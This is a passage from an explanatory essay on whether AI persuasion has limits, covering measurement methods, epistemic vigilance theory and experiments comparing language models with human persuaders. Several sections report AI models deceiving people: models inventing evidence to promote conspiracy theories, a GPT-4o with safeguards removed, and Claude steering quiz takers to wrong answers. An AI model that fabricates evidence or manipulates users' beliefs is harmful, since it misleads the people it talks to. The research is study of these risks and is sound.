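# Limits on AI persuasion: how far people can be persuaded and how far the technology can improve

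## What a limit on persuasion would be, and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is the use of communication to change what another person believes, feels or does. Until recently, nearly all persuaders were people, such as canvassers, advertisers, and doctors urging patients to quit smoking. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, now persuade people in typed conversation, and researchers have run large experiments to measure how well they do it.

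How much more persuasive AI can become is unsettled. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, across 707 political issues. The team came from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They expected AI to keep becoming more persuasive in the near future, but they named three possible limits. The computing power needed to train ever larger models may run short. Influential theories of communication imply "hard psychological limits" to how far people can be persuaded. And perhaps most important, in the team's view, people outside a paid survey may not want to sustain long and demanding political conversations with a machine.

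Two years earlier, in October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had posted that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which mentioned no limit and did not specify a task or an audience. AI has since out-argued the best human debaters in typed chats about government policy, but talking a stranger out of a religion is a different task. "Superhuman" is also a comparison with people, while a limit is a level on a scale. An AI could beat every human persuader and still be just below a limit that human psychology sets for both, so Altman and the theorists of hard limits could all be right.

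Altman later said in an interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than a deliberate takeover. Burtell and Woodside had already proposed a definition that doesn't require intent in *Artificial Influence* (2023), where AI persuasion is any process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users.

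### Four kinds of limit

People use the word "limit" for at least four different things in this debate.

One possible limit is a ceiling in the persuadee, the person whose attitude, belief or behaviour the persuader tries to change. A ceiling is a level of persuasion that no persuader could exceed, however much it improved. For example, if the best possible case for nuclear power, perfectly delivered, would move a committed opponent 15 points on a 100-point scale, a more capable model could not move that person any further.

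A technical limit is one in the persuader. Models stop improving because computing power, data or training methods run out, although a better model would still persuade people more. This looks the same as a limit in the people being persuaded, because in both cases newer models come out and the measured effect stays flat. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to improve the persuader in another way. If making models larger stops helping but a new kind of training still increases the effect, the limit was not in the people. The 2025 study gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, since two versions of the same OpenAI model, thought to be equal in size, differed clearly in how much they persuaded people.

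Exposure also limits persuasion, because a persuader can't change the mind of someone who never encounters it or who leaves after two messages. Reluctance to talk politics with a machine reduces exposure, and so can restrictions on platform access. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out that the platforms where AI could reach people control access through authentication and verification, and will probably tighten these controls as AI grows more powerful.

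After being persuaded, people may return to their old view within weeks, or keep the new one and never act on it. The psychologists Hovland, Janis and Kelley drew attention to this in 1953. According to Burtell and Woodside, their point was that a person can appear persuaded but show no lasting change in behaviour.

Because the four limits act together, the tightest one may have little to do with how easily people change their minds. In a made-up example, one adult in ten in a town talks with a persuasive AI, the conversation moves their opinions by 10 points on average, and 40% of that change lasts six months. Six months later, the town's average opinion has moved by 0.1 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.4 points. Doubling either the AI's persuasiveness or the number of people who talk to it would raise that to 0.8 points.

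### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Diminishing returns means that each additional unit of input adds less persuasion than the last. This can happen whether or not persuasion has a ceiling, and the two cases are easy to confuse.

Suppose successive improvements to a model add 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, each gain half the one before. If this pattern continues, the total has a ceiling of 16 points. Gains of 8, 4, 2.7 and 2 points (8 divided by one, two, three and four) also shrink, but if that pattern continues, the total has no upper limit. After four improvements, the totals are 15 and about 16.7 points. The margins of error in the 2026 experiments were about 1.5 points either way on a typical comparison, so a study of that size could barely distinguish the two patterns at this stage, even though they imply very different forecasts.

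In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a curve to data from 19 models, in which persuasive effect rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Returns diminish because each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of persuasion but takes ten times as much extra computing power as the one before. The formula has no ceiling, though budgets might limit the increase in practice. A ceiling could still exist, because a straight line through the range of models tested so far cannot rule out a bend beyond it.

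### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A limit on persuasion need not apply to every way of getting people to do things. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats coercion and persuasion as different kinds of influence. It defines coercion as influence through "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of violence, and persuasion as shaping a belief or an action in a way that the target could, at least in theory, resist. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers facts, reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information.

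Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups the main accounts by whether they treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Some theorists doubt that any single definition will work. Nagging and guilt trips count against the idea that manipulation is always hidden, because the target can hardly miss them.

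In practice, different kinds of persuasion mix. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. If an experiment records only whether the client exercises more, researchers cannot tell which part worked. For this reason, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative", even though they set out to study manipulation. In a study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, they counted the manipulative cues in the AI's messages and separately measured the changes in belief and behaviour that followed. The number of cues did not consistently predict the size of the change.

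A threat can make a person sign a petition without changing their mind about it, so successful coercion doesn't show how persuadable people are. Manipulation is harder to exclude when interpreting a limit on persuasion. If honest argument stops working at some point, a persuader willing to lie might still persuade people further, and an experiment with models that use only honest arguments would miss this. The 2025 study provides a little evidence against this possibility, since telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive. But that result comes from a single model, and inventing facts is only one of many manipulative techniques.

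### The standard experiment

Most of the figures in this field come from one basic design. In the 2025 study, participants passed a short writing test, gave some personal details, and received one political issue at random. They rated their agreement with three statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. A computer then randomly assigned them to a condition. Those in the main treatment group chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a stated position. They had to complete at least two exchanges and could continue for up to ten. On average, they completed seven in about nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same three statements again.

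The persuasive effect is the difference between the final average score of the people who had the persuasive conversation (the treatment group) and that of a control group who did not. If the treatment group goes from 60 to 72 while the control group goes from 60 to 62, the effect is 10 points, not 12, because the treatment group would have moved 2 points anyway, perhaps from thinking about the issue or answering the question twice. Random assignment justifies this subtraction because, with enough people, the two groups differ on average only in whether they had the conversation.

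Control groups are less standard, and the choice changes what the measured effect means. In the 2025 study, the control group had no persuasive conversation. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, which also removes any effect of chatting itself. Akbulut and colleagues used a harder comparison, in which the control group read information cards that favoured one side. An AI that shifts opinions 5 points more than one-sided cards do may well be as persuasive as one that shifts them 10 points more than a non-political chat does.

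Two weaknesses of the design come up often. The first is that some people drop out after the conversation, and those who found it annoying may be more likely to leave. In the 2025 study, between 1.7% and 3.5% left at this stage, and the main results held when the researchers assumed that none of them had changed their minds. The second is that people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that part of the AI's effect remained when they surveyed people again five to ten months later, which would be unlikely if people had only been trying to please the researcher.

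Automated tests, in which one model tries to persuade another that plays the part of a human, are cheaper and faster than tests on people. But how far the simulated person can be persuaded depends on how its designers built it, so such tests cannot establish how far real people can be persuaded.

### Units, and what a bounded scale can hide

One of the two main units researchers use to report effects is the percentage point (pp). It means one point on a 0 to 100 attitude scale or, when the outcome is a yes or a no, one person in every hundred. A 10 pp effect on attitudes is therefore an average shift of ten points along the scale, while a 10 pp effect on voting is ten more voters in every hundred.

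The other unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Researchers can use it to compare studies with different scales, such as a 0 to 100 rating and a seven-point questionnaire. If answers on the 100-point scale have an SD of 25, a 10-point effect is 0.4 SD. In a more uniform group, with an SD of 20, the same 10-point effect is 0.5 SD.

A scale with a maximum also limits how much persuasion a study can measure. If average agreement starts at 60 out of 100, no persuader, human or machine, can produce an average gain above 40. The scale can reduce measured gains well before that limit. Suppose half the participants start at 40 and half at 80, and a persuader is strong enough to raise each person's score by 30 points. The first half reach 70, but the others stop at 100 after gaining only 20, so the average gain is 25. A persuader twice as strong brings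 everyone to 100, for an average gain of 40, and one three times as strong produces the same gain.

| Push per person | Gain, starting at 40 | Gain, starting at 80 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| 60 points | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 points | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The persuader's strength rises in equal steps, but the average gain levels off because the scale has no higher numbers for people to choose. A reader who saw only the last column might mistake this for a limit of human psychology.

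Experimenters know that the top of a response scale can limit the effects they measure, so for the first set of conversations in the 2025 study they chose issues with moderate initial support, to leave room in both directions. The limit still affects some results. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 pp among people whose starting agreement was fairly low and 3.7 pp among those whose starting agreement was fairly high, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that part of the difference is due to lack of room. But the AI's average effect in the main experiments was about 14 pp, which would leave most of the room unused from a starting point near the middle of the scale. If effects levelled off at that level, the top of the scale would be a poor explanation on its own. Outcomes measured in money also have a maximum. When the same team measured donations, participants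 could give no more than a £1 bonus.

For yes-or-no outcomes, economists can partly adjust for how many people were already persuaded by using the persuasion rate. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010) defines it as the share of people who change their behaviour among those who received the message and were not already persuaded. It equals the difference between the treated and untreated groups in the share who act, divided by the difference in the share who were exposed, and divided again by the share who would not have acted without the message. If everyone hears a message and support rises from 60% to 64%, the rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. The same 4-point rise from 90% gives a rate of 4 out of 10, or 40%.

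The calculation depends just as much on how many people the message reached, which is often a guess. The same total effect can come from weak persuasion or a small audience. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, estimates that blame has a persuasion rate of 0.94% on donations, assuming the message reached everyone. If it reached only a tenth of them, the same data imply a rate of about 9.45%.

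*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) discusses a Chinese reform of political education in high schools. A small average effect could mean that few students were left to persuade, in which case better targeting might help. It could also mean that the new curriculum persuaded only a small share of those who were left, in which case a better curriculum might help. The paper sorts students into the already persuaded, those whom the treatment persuades, and the "never-persuadable". The last group consists of students whom this particular curriculum did not move. A different one might have, so the size of that group is not necessarily a ceiling on persuasion.

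Averages also don't show how change is spread across people. An effect of 10 points could mean that everybody shifted by 10, or that one person in five shifted by 50 and the rest didn't move. The second pattern would count against the view that minds move only a little. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI, which sounds much larger than an average of 14 points. But that percentage counts a person who goes from 45 to 55 the same as one who goes from 5 to 95, and it includes some people who would have switched without any persuasion. Researchers can't fully determine how far each person moved, because they can't observe how the same person would have answered that day without the conversation. With a control group, they can estimate that answer only for the average.

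## The argument that human psychology sets a hard limit

The best-developed argument that human psychology limits persuasion is based on evolution. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposes that humans have a set of mental checks for deciding whom and what to believe, and that these checks evolved because people sometimes mislead each other. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, a co-author of the paper, took the idea further in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). According to a summary by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in 2024, Mercier concludes that people are too hard to influence rather than too easy, and that preachers, politicians and advertisers almost never change public opinion by much.

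McKenna, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, applied the theory to AI in a draft paper, *Sophistry on Steroids?*. McKenna argues that persuasion is inherently difficult because people are vigilant, and that new technology is unlikely to change that. On this view, AI may never be much more persuasive than humans, because there may be limits to how far people can be persuaded. When McKenna wrote the paper, studies had found AI roughly as persuasive as humans. AI has since overtaken expert humans in text conversations, but there could still be a limit above the level those experts reach.

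The argument has four steps:

1. Listeners who believed everything they heard would have lost out to speakers who exploited them.
2. People therefore evolved to check how plausible a claim is, who is making it and how good the arguments for it are.
3. These checks keep influence small when it runs against a person's interests or existing beliefs.
4. A more skilled persuader faces the same checks, and so gains little.

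### Why gullible listeners would lose out

Listeners want true and useful information, but speakers want to produce some effect on them, and a false message may do this best. Sperber and colleagues argue that if listeners had no defence against false messages, communication could harm them more than it helped. Yet humans depend on communication for nearly everything, which suggests that they can tell good information from bad well enough to benefit overall.

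The biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague made a general version of this argument about animals in the 1970s and 1980s. Signals last only if senders and receivers both benefit on average. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mercier gives the example of gazelles that jump on the spot in front of wild dogs. A sick or old gazelle can't do this, so the jump is good evidence to the dogs that the gazelle would outrun them. Most human statements carry no such proof, so listeners have to judge whether to believe them, as Mercier and Sperber explain in *Why do humans reason?* (2011).

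This step is plausible, but it is about averages. Suppose a person believes 100 messages, of which 99 bring a benefit of 1 unit each and one brings a loss of 20. Believing everything still leaves this person 79 units ahead. Natural selection would favour a defence against the harmful message only if the defence itself lost the person less than 20 units, for instance through time spent checking or good advice wrongly rejected. So people probably have defences against common and harmful kinds of deception. It doesn't follow that they have one against a persuader that has existed for only a few years.

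Mercier accepts that human minds evolved for a different world from today's, but he thinks the mismatch does limited damage. He compares information with food. Cheap calories are everywhere, yet even overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. Similarly, he says, people sometimes accept bad information, but they more often make the mistake of rejecting good information. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because a small daily surplus of food over many years is enough to make people obese.

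### How people check what others tell them

Some psychologists have argued that people believe first and doubt later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked participants to learn words supposedly from Hopi, a Native American language, through sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". The word TRUE or FALSE followed each sentence. When the experimenters distracted participants at that moment, the participants later tended to remember false sentences as true.

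Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody has a reason to care what a Monishna is, and that checking takes effort. In 2005, other researchers ran similar experiments with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found that people no longer accepted them automatically.

The reply preserves the claim that people are vigilant, but it also implies that they check less when a subject doesn't matter to them. Many participants in AI experiments may care little about the policy they are assigned. If so, the experiments would overstate how far the same AI could move people on issues that affect their own lives.

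When people check a speaker, they look for competence and good intentions. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have both, and by age four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information. According to *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025), researchers still have a poor understanding of how adults combine a speaker's incentives and apparent intentions.

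People also check the claim itself. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, and the new claim may clash with them. Suppose someone believes Gil is a doctor, and a trusted friend says Gil is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so the listener has to give up either the belief that Gil is a doctor or some confidence in the friend.

Neither check is reliable against a good liar. In their 2010 paper, Sperber and colleagues concede that people are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training and even when the liar is three years old. The other check, comparing a claim with existing beliefs, works only if the listener knows something relevant. A person who has never read about the melting point of steel can't tell a real figure from an invented one. Sperber and colleagues also acknowledge that vigilance works mainly in face-to-face exchanges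 and does not stop mistaken ideas from spreading through whole populations.

### A limit on bad arguments

A vigilant listener can still change their mind if the speaker offers reasons. In an example from the 2010 paper, Barbara thinks that her friend Steve has a new girlfriend, but Andy doubts it. Barbara points out that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed these visits too, and when he thinks about them, Barbara's claim seems more likely.

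According to Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory, people evolved to reason mainly to convince others with arguments and to judge the arguments others gave them. People should therefore be biased when they defend their own views, but fairly good at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

Mercier and Sperber support this with a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo about a proposed exam for final-year students. Some participants heard a strong argument, such as data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed such an exam. Others heard a weak one, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should have to take the exam because graduate students did. Among people who would have to sit the exam, the strong arguments had much more influence than the weak ones.

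Mercier and Sperber also cite experiments with the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about 10% of people solve it alone, but in some experiments 80% solved it after discussing it in groups. Transcripts show that most participants changed their answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong.

This makes it hard to use the theory to predict a ceiling. If people change their minds when they hear good arguments, a persuader that finds better arguments will persuade them more. Its gains would stop when it ran out of good arguments, which could take a long time for many political questions. The limit would depend on how much evidence there is for a position, and would be strict only when the case for that position was poor.

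Mercier himself told 80,000 Hours that people are most stubborn when they can't tell where information comes from and can't argue back. He thinks that with friends, family and colleagues, they mostly change their minds when they should. A chatbot isn't a friend, but unlike a leaflet it can answer objections, so the small effects of most campaign messages may be a poor guide to what conversation can achieve. Mercier and Sperber (2019) say that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works.

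The theory makes a testable prediction. If people can tell good arguments from bad ones, AI should be more persuasive when it argues for something true, even if it is free to lie.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. They were randomly assigned an AI that argued for or against the theory, then rated their belief again. In three of the experiments, the researchers told the AI it could invent evidence. An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

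The study had no control group without persuasion, because in earlier studies people who talked to an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The standard version produced similar results. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. In the fourth, they used newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence.

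| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

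Among the models allowed to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. Gemini did better arguing against conspiracy theories, while Claude did better arguing for them. The models that lied most were also not the most persuasive. Gemini made false claims about twice as often as Claude but raised belief less. A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points even when the researchers told it to argue for them.

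These results are evidence against the idea that people can filter out false arguments during a conversation. They are weaker evidence about whether people resist arguments that contradict their firm beliefs, because the researchers chose participants who were undecided.

Truth did have an advantage in producing large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The AI that promoted conspiracy theories persuaded many people slightly, while the one that opposed them got a smaller number to abandon the theory almost completely.

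The other advantage was in what people were willing to post publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After an AI had argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour rose by only about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading something that may be false, partly because it could damage their reputation. This caution could slow the spread of a false belief even when it doesn't stop people from adopting it.

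### The effect of accuracy and of corrections

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its persuasive effect by almost two-thirds when it argued for a conspiracy theory, but made no clear difference when it argued against one. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model made little attempt to promote the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. But even when the model did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard version's.

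This supports part of the argumentative theory. There is less honest evidence for a false claim than for a true one, and people responded less to the weaker case. But they couldn't tell honest evidence from invented evidence. A listener who has no reason to doubt that a made-up document exists can reasonably take it as evidence of a cover-up.

Accuracy also protects people less than the average suggests. Even in the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the conspiracy theory rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. A model can leave out context or place true facts side by side so that they suggest a false conclusion. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering, and checking each claim separately will not catch it.

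Everyone who had talked to an AI that promoted a conspiracy theory then received a correction. They read that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the second.

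So the new beliefs were not hard to correct, at least right away. But the correction was also a conversation with a persuasive AI, and it changed people's beliefs more than the original conversation had. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to undo the damage, but it is poor evidence for a psychological limit, since the same people changed their minds substantially in both directions within one sitting.

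### What people notice

Sperber and colleagues expected people to respond to signs that a speaker was dishonest. In Costello's first experiment, people showed little sign of noticing any. They rated the arguments of the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as stronger than those of the AI that opposed them (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5), and said it gave them more new information. They rated the two about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. This may be partly because the AI that opposed the theory had to tell people that something they half believed was wrong.

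People may also miss falsehoods because vigilance evolved for human speakers. A person who can answer detailed objections for ten minutes has usually studied the subject, so fluency is a fair sign of knowledge. A person who repeatedly lies to the same people also risks a bad reputation. A language model can easily write fluent, specific text about nearly anything, true or not, and it has no reputation among the user's friends to lose. Confidence may mislead people in the same way. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared the messages of AI and human persuaders and suggested that the AI may have done better because it expressed more conviction.

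But people do not ignore the source altogether. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, participants who trusted AI more before the conversation moved further in whichever direction the AI argued. Political views, religion, race and age did not reliably predict how far they moved. Participants seem to have applied a general opinion of AI to a particular system whose instructions they didn't know.

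### Whether people learn to resist

If the usual signs of dishonesty are missing, people might learn new ones. The simplest aid would be a label saying that an AI wrote the message. Costello's participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form had warned them that some information might be inaccurate. Their beliefs still moved by 12 points or more whenever the model argued as instructed and was free to lie. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in Hebrew by Havin and colleagues, in which AI was as persuasive as human partners on controversial topics even though people knew they were talking to an AI.

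Telling people they are talking to an AI therefore does not stop persuasion, though it might weaken it. Costello's experiments can't show by how much, because they had no comparison group of people who believed the AI was human.

The theory helps explain why an "AI" label might do little. Listeners want to know whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning. The label may suggest competence, but listeners can't tell from it what the operator wants. A notice that the system has instructions to argue for one side, whether or not that side is right, would be more useful. The corrections in Costello's experiments included such a warning, but people received it together with detailed rebuttals, so the effect of the warning alone is unknown.

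Experience could also teach people to resist. Liu and colleagues studied this with a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. They recruited 1,242 people online and paid the quiz takers for correct answers. Some quiz takers worked alone, and others chatted with a partner, either a person or the AI Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner tried to steer them to the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and to the wrong answer on the others. Human partners earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

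The researchers measured compliance, the share of questions on which people chose the answer that their partner argued for.

| Partner's aim | Compliance with Claude | Compliance with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Compliance rates include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so they don't measure persuasion alone. This probably explains part of the gap between the two rows, since people who already know the right answer will "comply" with truthful advice. The comparison between Claude and the human partners is fairer, because the questions came from the same pool. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it was truthful and 10.3 when it was deceptive. Paying people for correct answers did not make them vigilant enough to remove the larger lead, although most still avoided the wrong answer.

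Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, but the human partners' influence did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. This is the clearest sign in these studies that people can learn to resist an AI persuader, and they did so within ten questions.

Yet the human partners were also trying to mislead people on about half the questions, so the same lesson should have reduced their influence too. Claude may have had more influence to lose, or its confident style may have begun to look suspicious when its answers proved wrong. The conditions also favoured learning, because the persuader was often wrong and each question had a right answer. A political chatbot, by contrast, may always argue for the same side, on questions with no established answer, and an AI that gives good advice on most subjects would earn trust that it could use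 to persuade people on others.

Regular use of AI might have a similar effect. In Costello's pooled data, people who often used AI were persuaded less than those who didn't. They may have learned to be careful, or people who are harder to persuade may choose to use AI more. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to tell which explanation is right.

### Whether a better persuader gains little

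Even if people were vigilant in all the ways that Sperber and colleagues describe, a better persuader could still gain a lot, because vigilant listeners reject weak arguments but accept strong ones. A listener who rejects nine of a mediocre persuader's ten points might accept five from a persuader who makes five good ones.

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI shifted attitudes further than championship debaters did, so the debaters had not reached a limit set by human psychology. Costello's results suggest that GPT-4o had not reached one either. It moved beliefs by 12 to 14 points when it was free to lie, while Claude, Gemini and Grok moved them by 16 to 25. The comparison is rough because participants in the later experiment were younger and had longer conversations than those in the first two.

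A ceiling might exist for some people and not for others. Costello and colleagues used a statistical method to sort participants by how far AI could move them, then compared the beliefs of those who heard the case for a theory with the beliefs of those who heard the case against it. The gap was 39.1 points in the most movable quarter and still 17.5 points in the least movable, or nearly 9 points in each direction if the two sides were equally effective.

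The theory is most likely to hold for people with firm beliefs, but Costello and colleagues excluded them. Political opponents are the nearest substitute in the other experiments, and almost half of those who talked to the AI in the 2026 study ended up on its side of the issue. But someone who opposes a policy at 40 on a 100-point scale is only mildly committed. A religious faith or a lifelong party loyalty is tied to many more beliefs, and a new claim would have to fit all of them. Vigilance theory therefore gives a clear reason to expect more resistance there, but it doesn't specify at how many points that resistance would become a ceiling.

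## What political campaign research shows about how far people move

Party loyalty is one of the firmest commitments that professional persuaders try to overcome, and American campaigns spend heavily trying to do so. In the 1940s and 1950s, political scientists concluded that campaigns had "minimal effects" on how people voted. Most later reviews rejected that conclusion, but randomised experiments on real campaigns have since produced results much closer to it. People who argue that persuasion is hard usually cite these experiments.

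### Contact close to an election

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies with nine of their own to measure how well American campaigns win votes through mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising. Their best guess from the earlier studies was that contact in the last two months before a general election, where the parties' nominees face each other, persuaded about one voter in 800. Their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

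For the new studies, Kalla and Broockman worked with a national organisation that canvasses door to door. It recruited voters by mail for online surveys on many subjects, then sent canvassers to their homes. A randomly chosen group heard a case for a candidate, built around the issue each voter had just named as most important. The others heard an unrelated message, so the researchers could compare people who had come to the door in both groups. When they combined these results with earlier studies of visits and calls in the last two months of a campaign, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

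The same kinds of contact worked better early in a campaign, but the effect didn't last. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that had measured it over time.

| Type of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured again later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television, race for governor | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
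| Doorstep visits, Ohio Senate race | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doorstep visits, state special election | +5.8 | +1.9 | not measured |

All figures are in percentage points, and only the immediate effects of early contact are clearly different from zero.

The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, so poor canvassing doesn't explain these results. Kalla and Broockman think the difference comes from the information voters already have. By the end of a general election campaign, voters have learned from the news most of what a canvasser could tell them, and they have remembered the parts they care about. Most voters settle the rest by the candidates' party labels. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so an argument can have more effect.

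Campaigns can still find some people to persuade late in a general election. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it, then wrote to tell them that their Republican senator did not consistently share their view. This moved their votes by 3.9 points. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, describe how their partner organisation ran early experiments to learn which voters responded. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit won an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. But few campaigns can afford these surveys and experiments.

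### Advertisements that people actually watch

A real advertisement reaches many people who aren't paying attention. In a survey experiment, participants watch the advertisement and then answer questions, so it has a much better chance of persuading them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 such experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed 34,000 Americans either campaign advertisements, from a set of 49, or a car insurance advertisement.

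On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2% of the scale's range. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

Coppock and colleagues also checked whether this average hid large effects on some groups, or opposite effects that cancelled out, and found little sign of either. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people in competitive and uncompetitive states. Attacks worked about as well as positive messages.

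Experiments like these can mislead if researchers publish only the striking results. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by analysing the complete archive of tests that 51 campaigns had run on the platform Swayable. The archive covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. All the advertisements supported Democrats or opposed Republicans.

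| Contest | Average effect on vote choice | SD of true effects across advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The last column shows how much better a good advertisement is than an ordinary one, after the researchers removed the variation due to chance. The relative difference is large, and an advertisement can easily be 50% more effective than average. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that campaigns should spend over a tenth of their media budgets on finding the best ones. Campaigns have to test advertisements because theory is little help in predicting which will work. Features such as tone, emotion and the choice of speaker explained little of the variation, and those that seemed to work in 2018 often did not in 2020.

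In absolute terms, though, even the best advertisements have small effects. If the effects follow a bell curve, a 2020 presidential advertisement more effective than about 98% of the others would move vote choice by only 1.4 points. This is fairly good evidence of a limit on what a short video can do in a presidential race, because campaigns have had decades of practice and a strong incentive to make better ones.

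### Small shifts in the same direction

People move further on policies than on candidates. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) draws on many survey experiments to argue that people on opposing sides respond to information in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. He puts the usual effect of an opinion article, a video or a summary of research at about five percentage points, or 0.1 SD.

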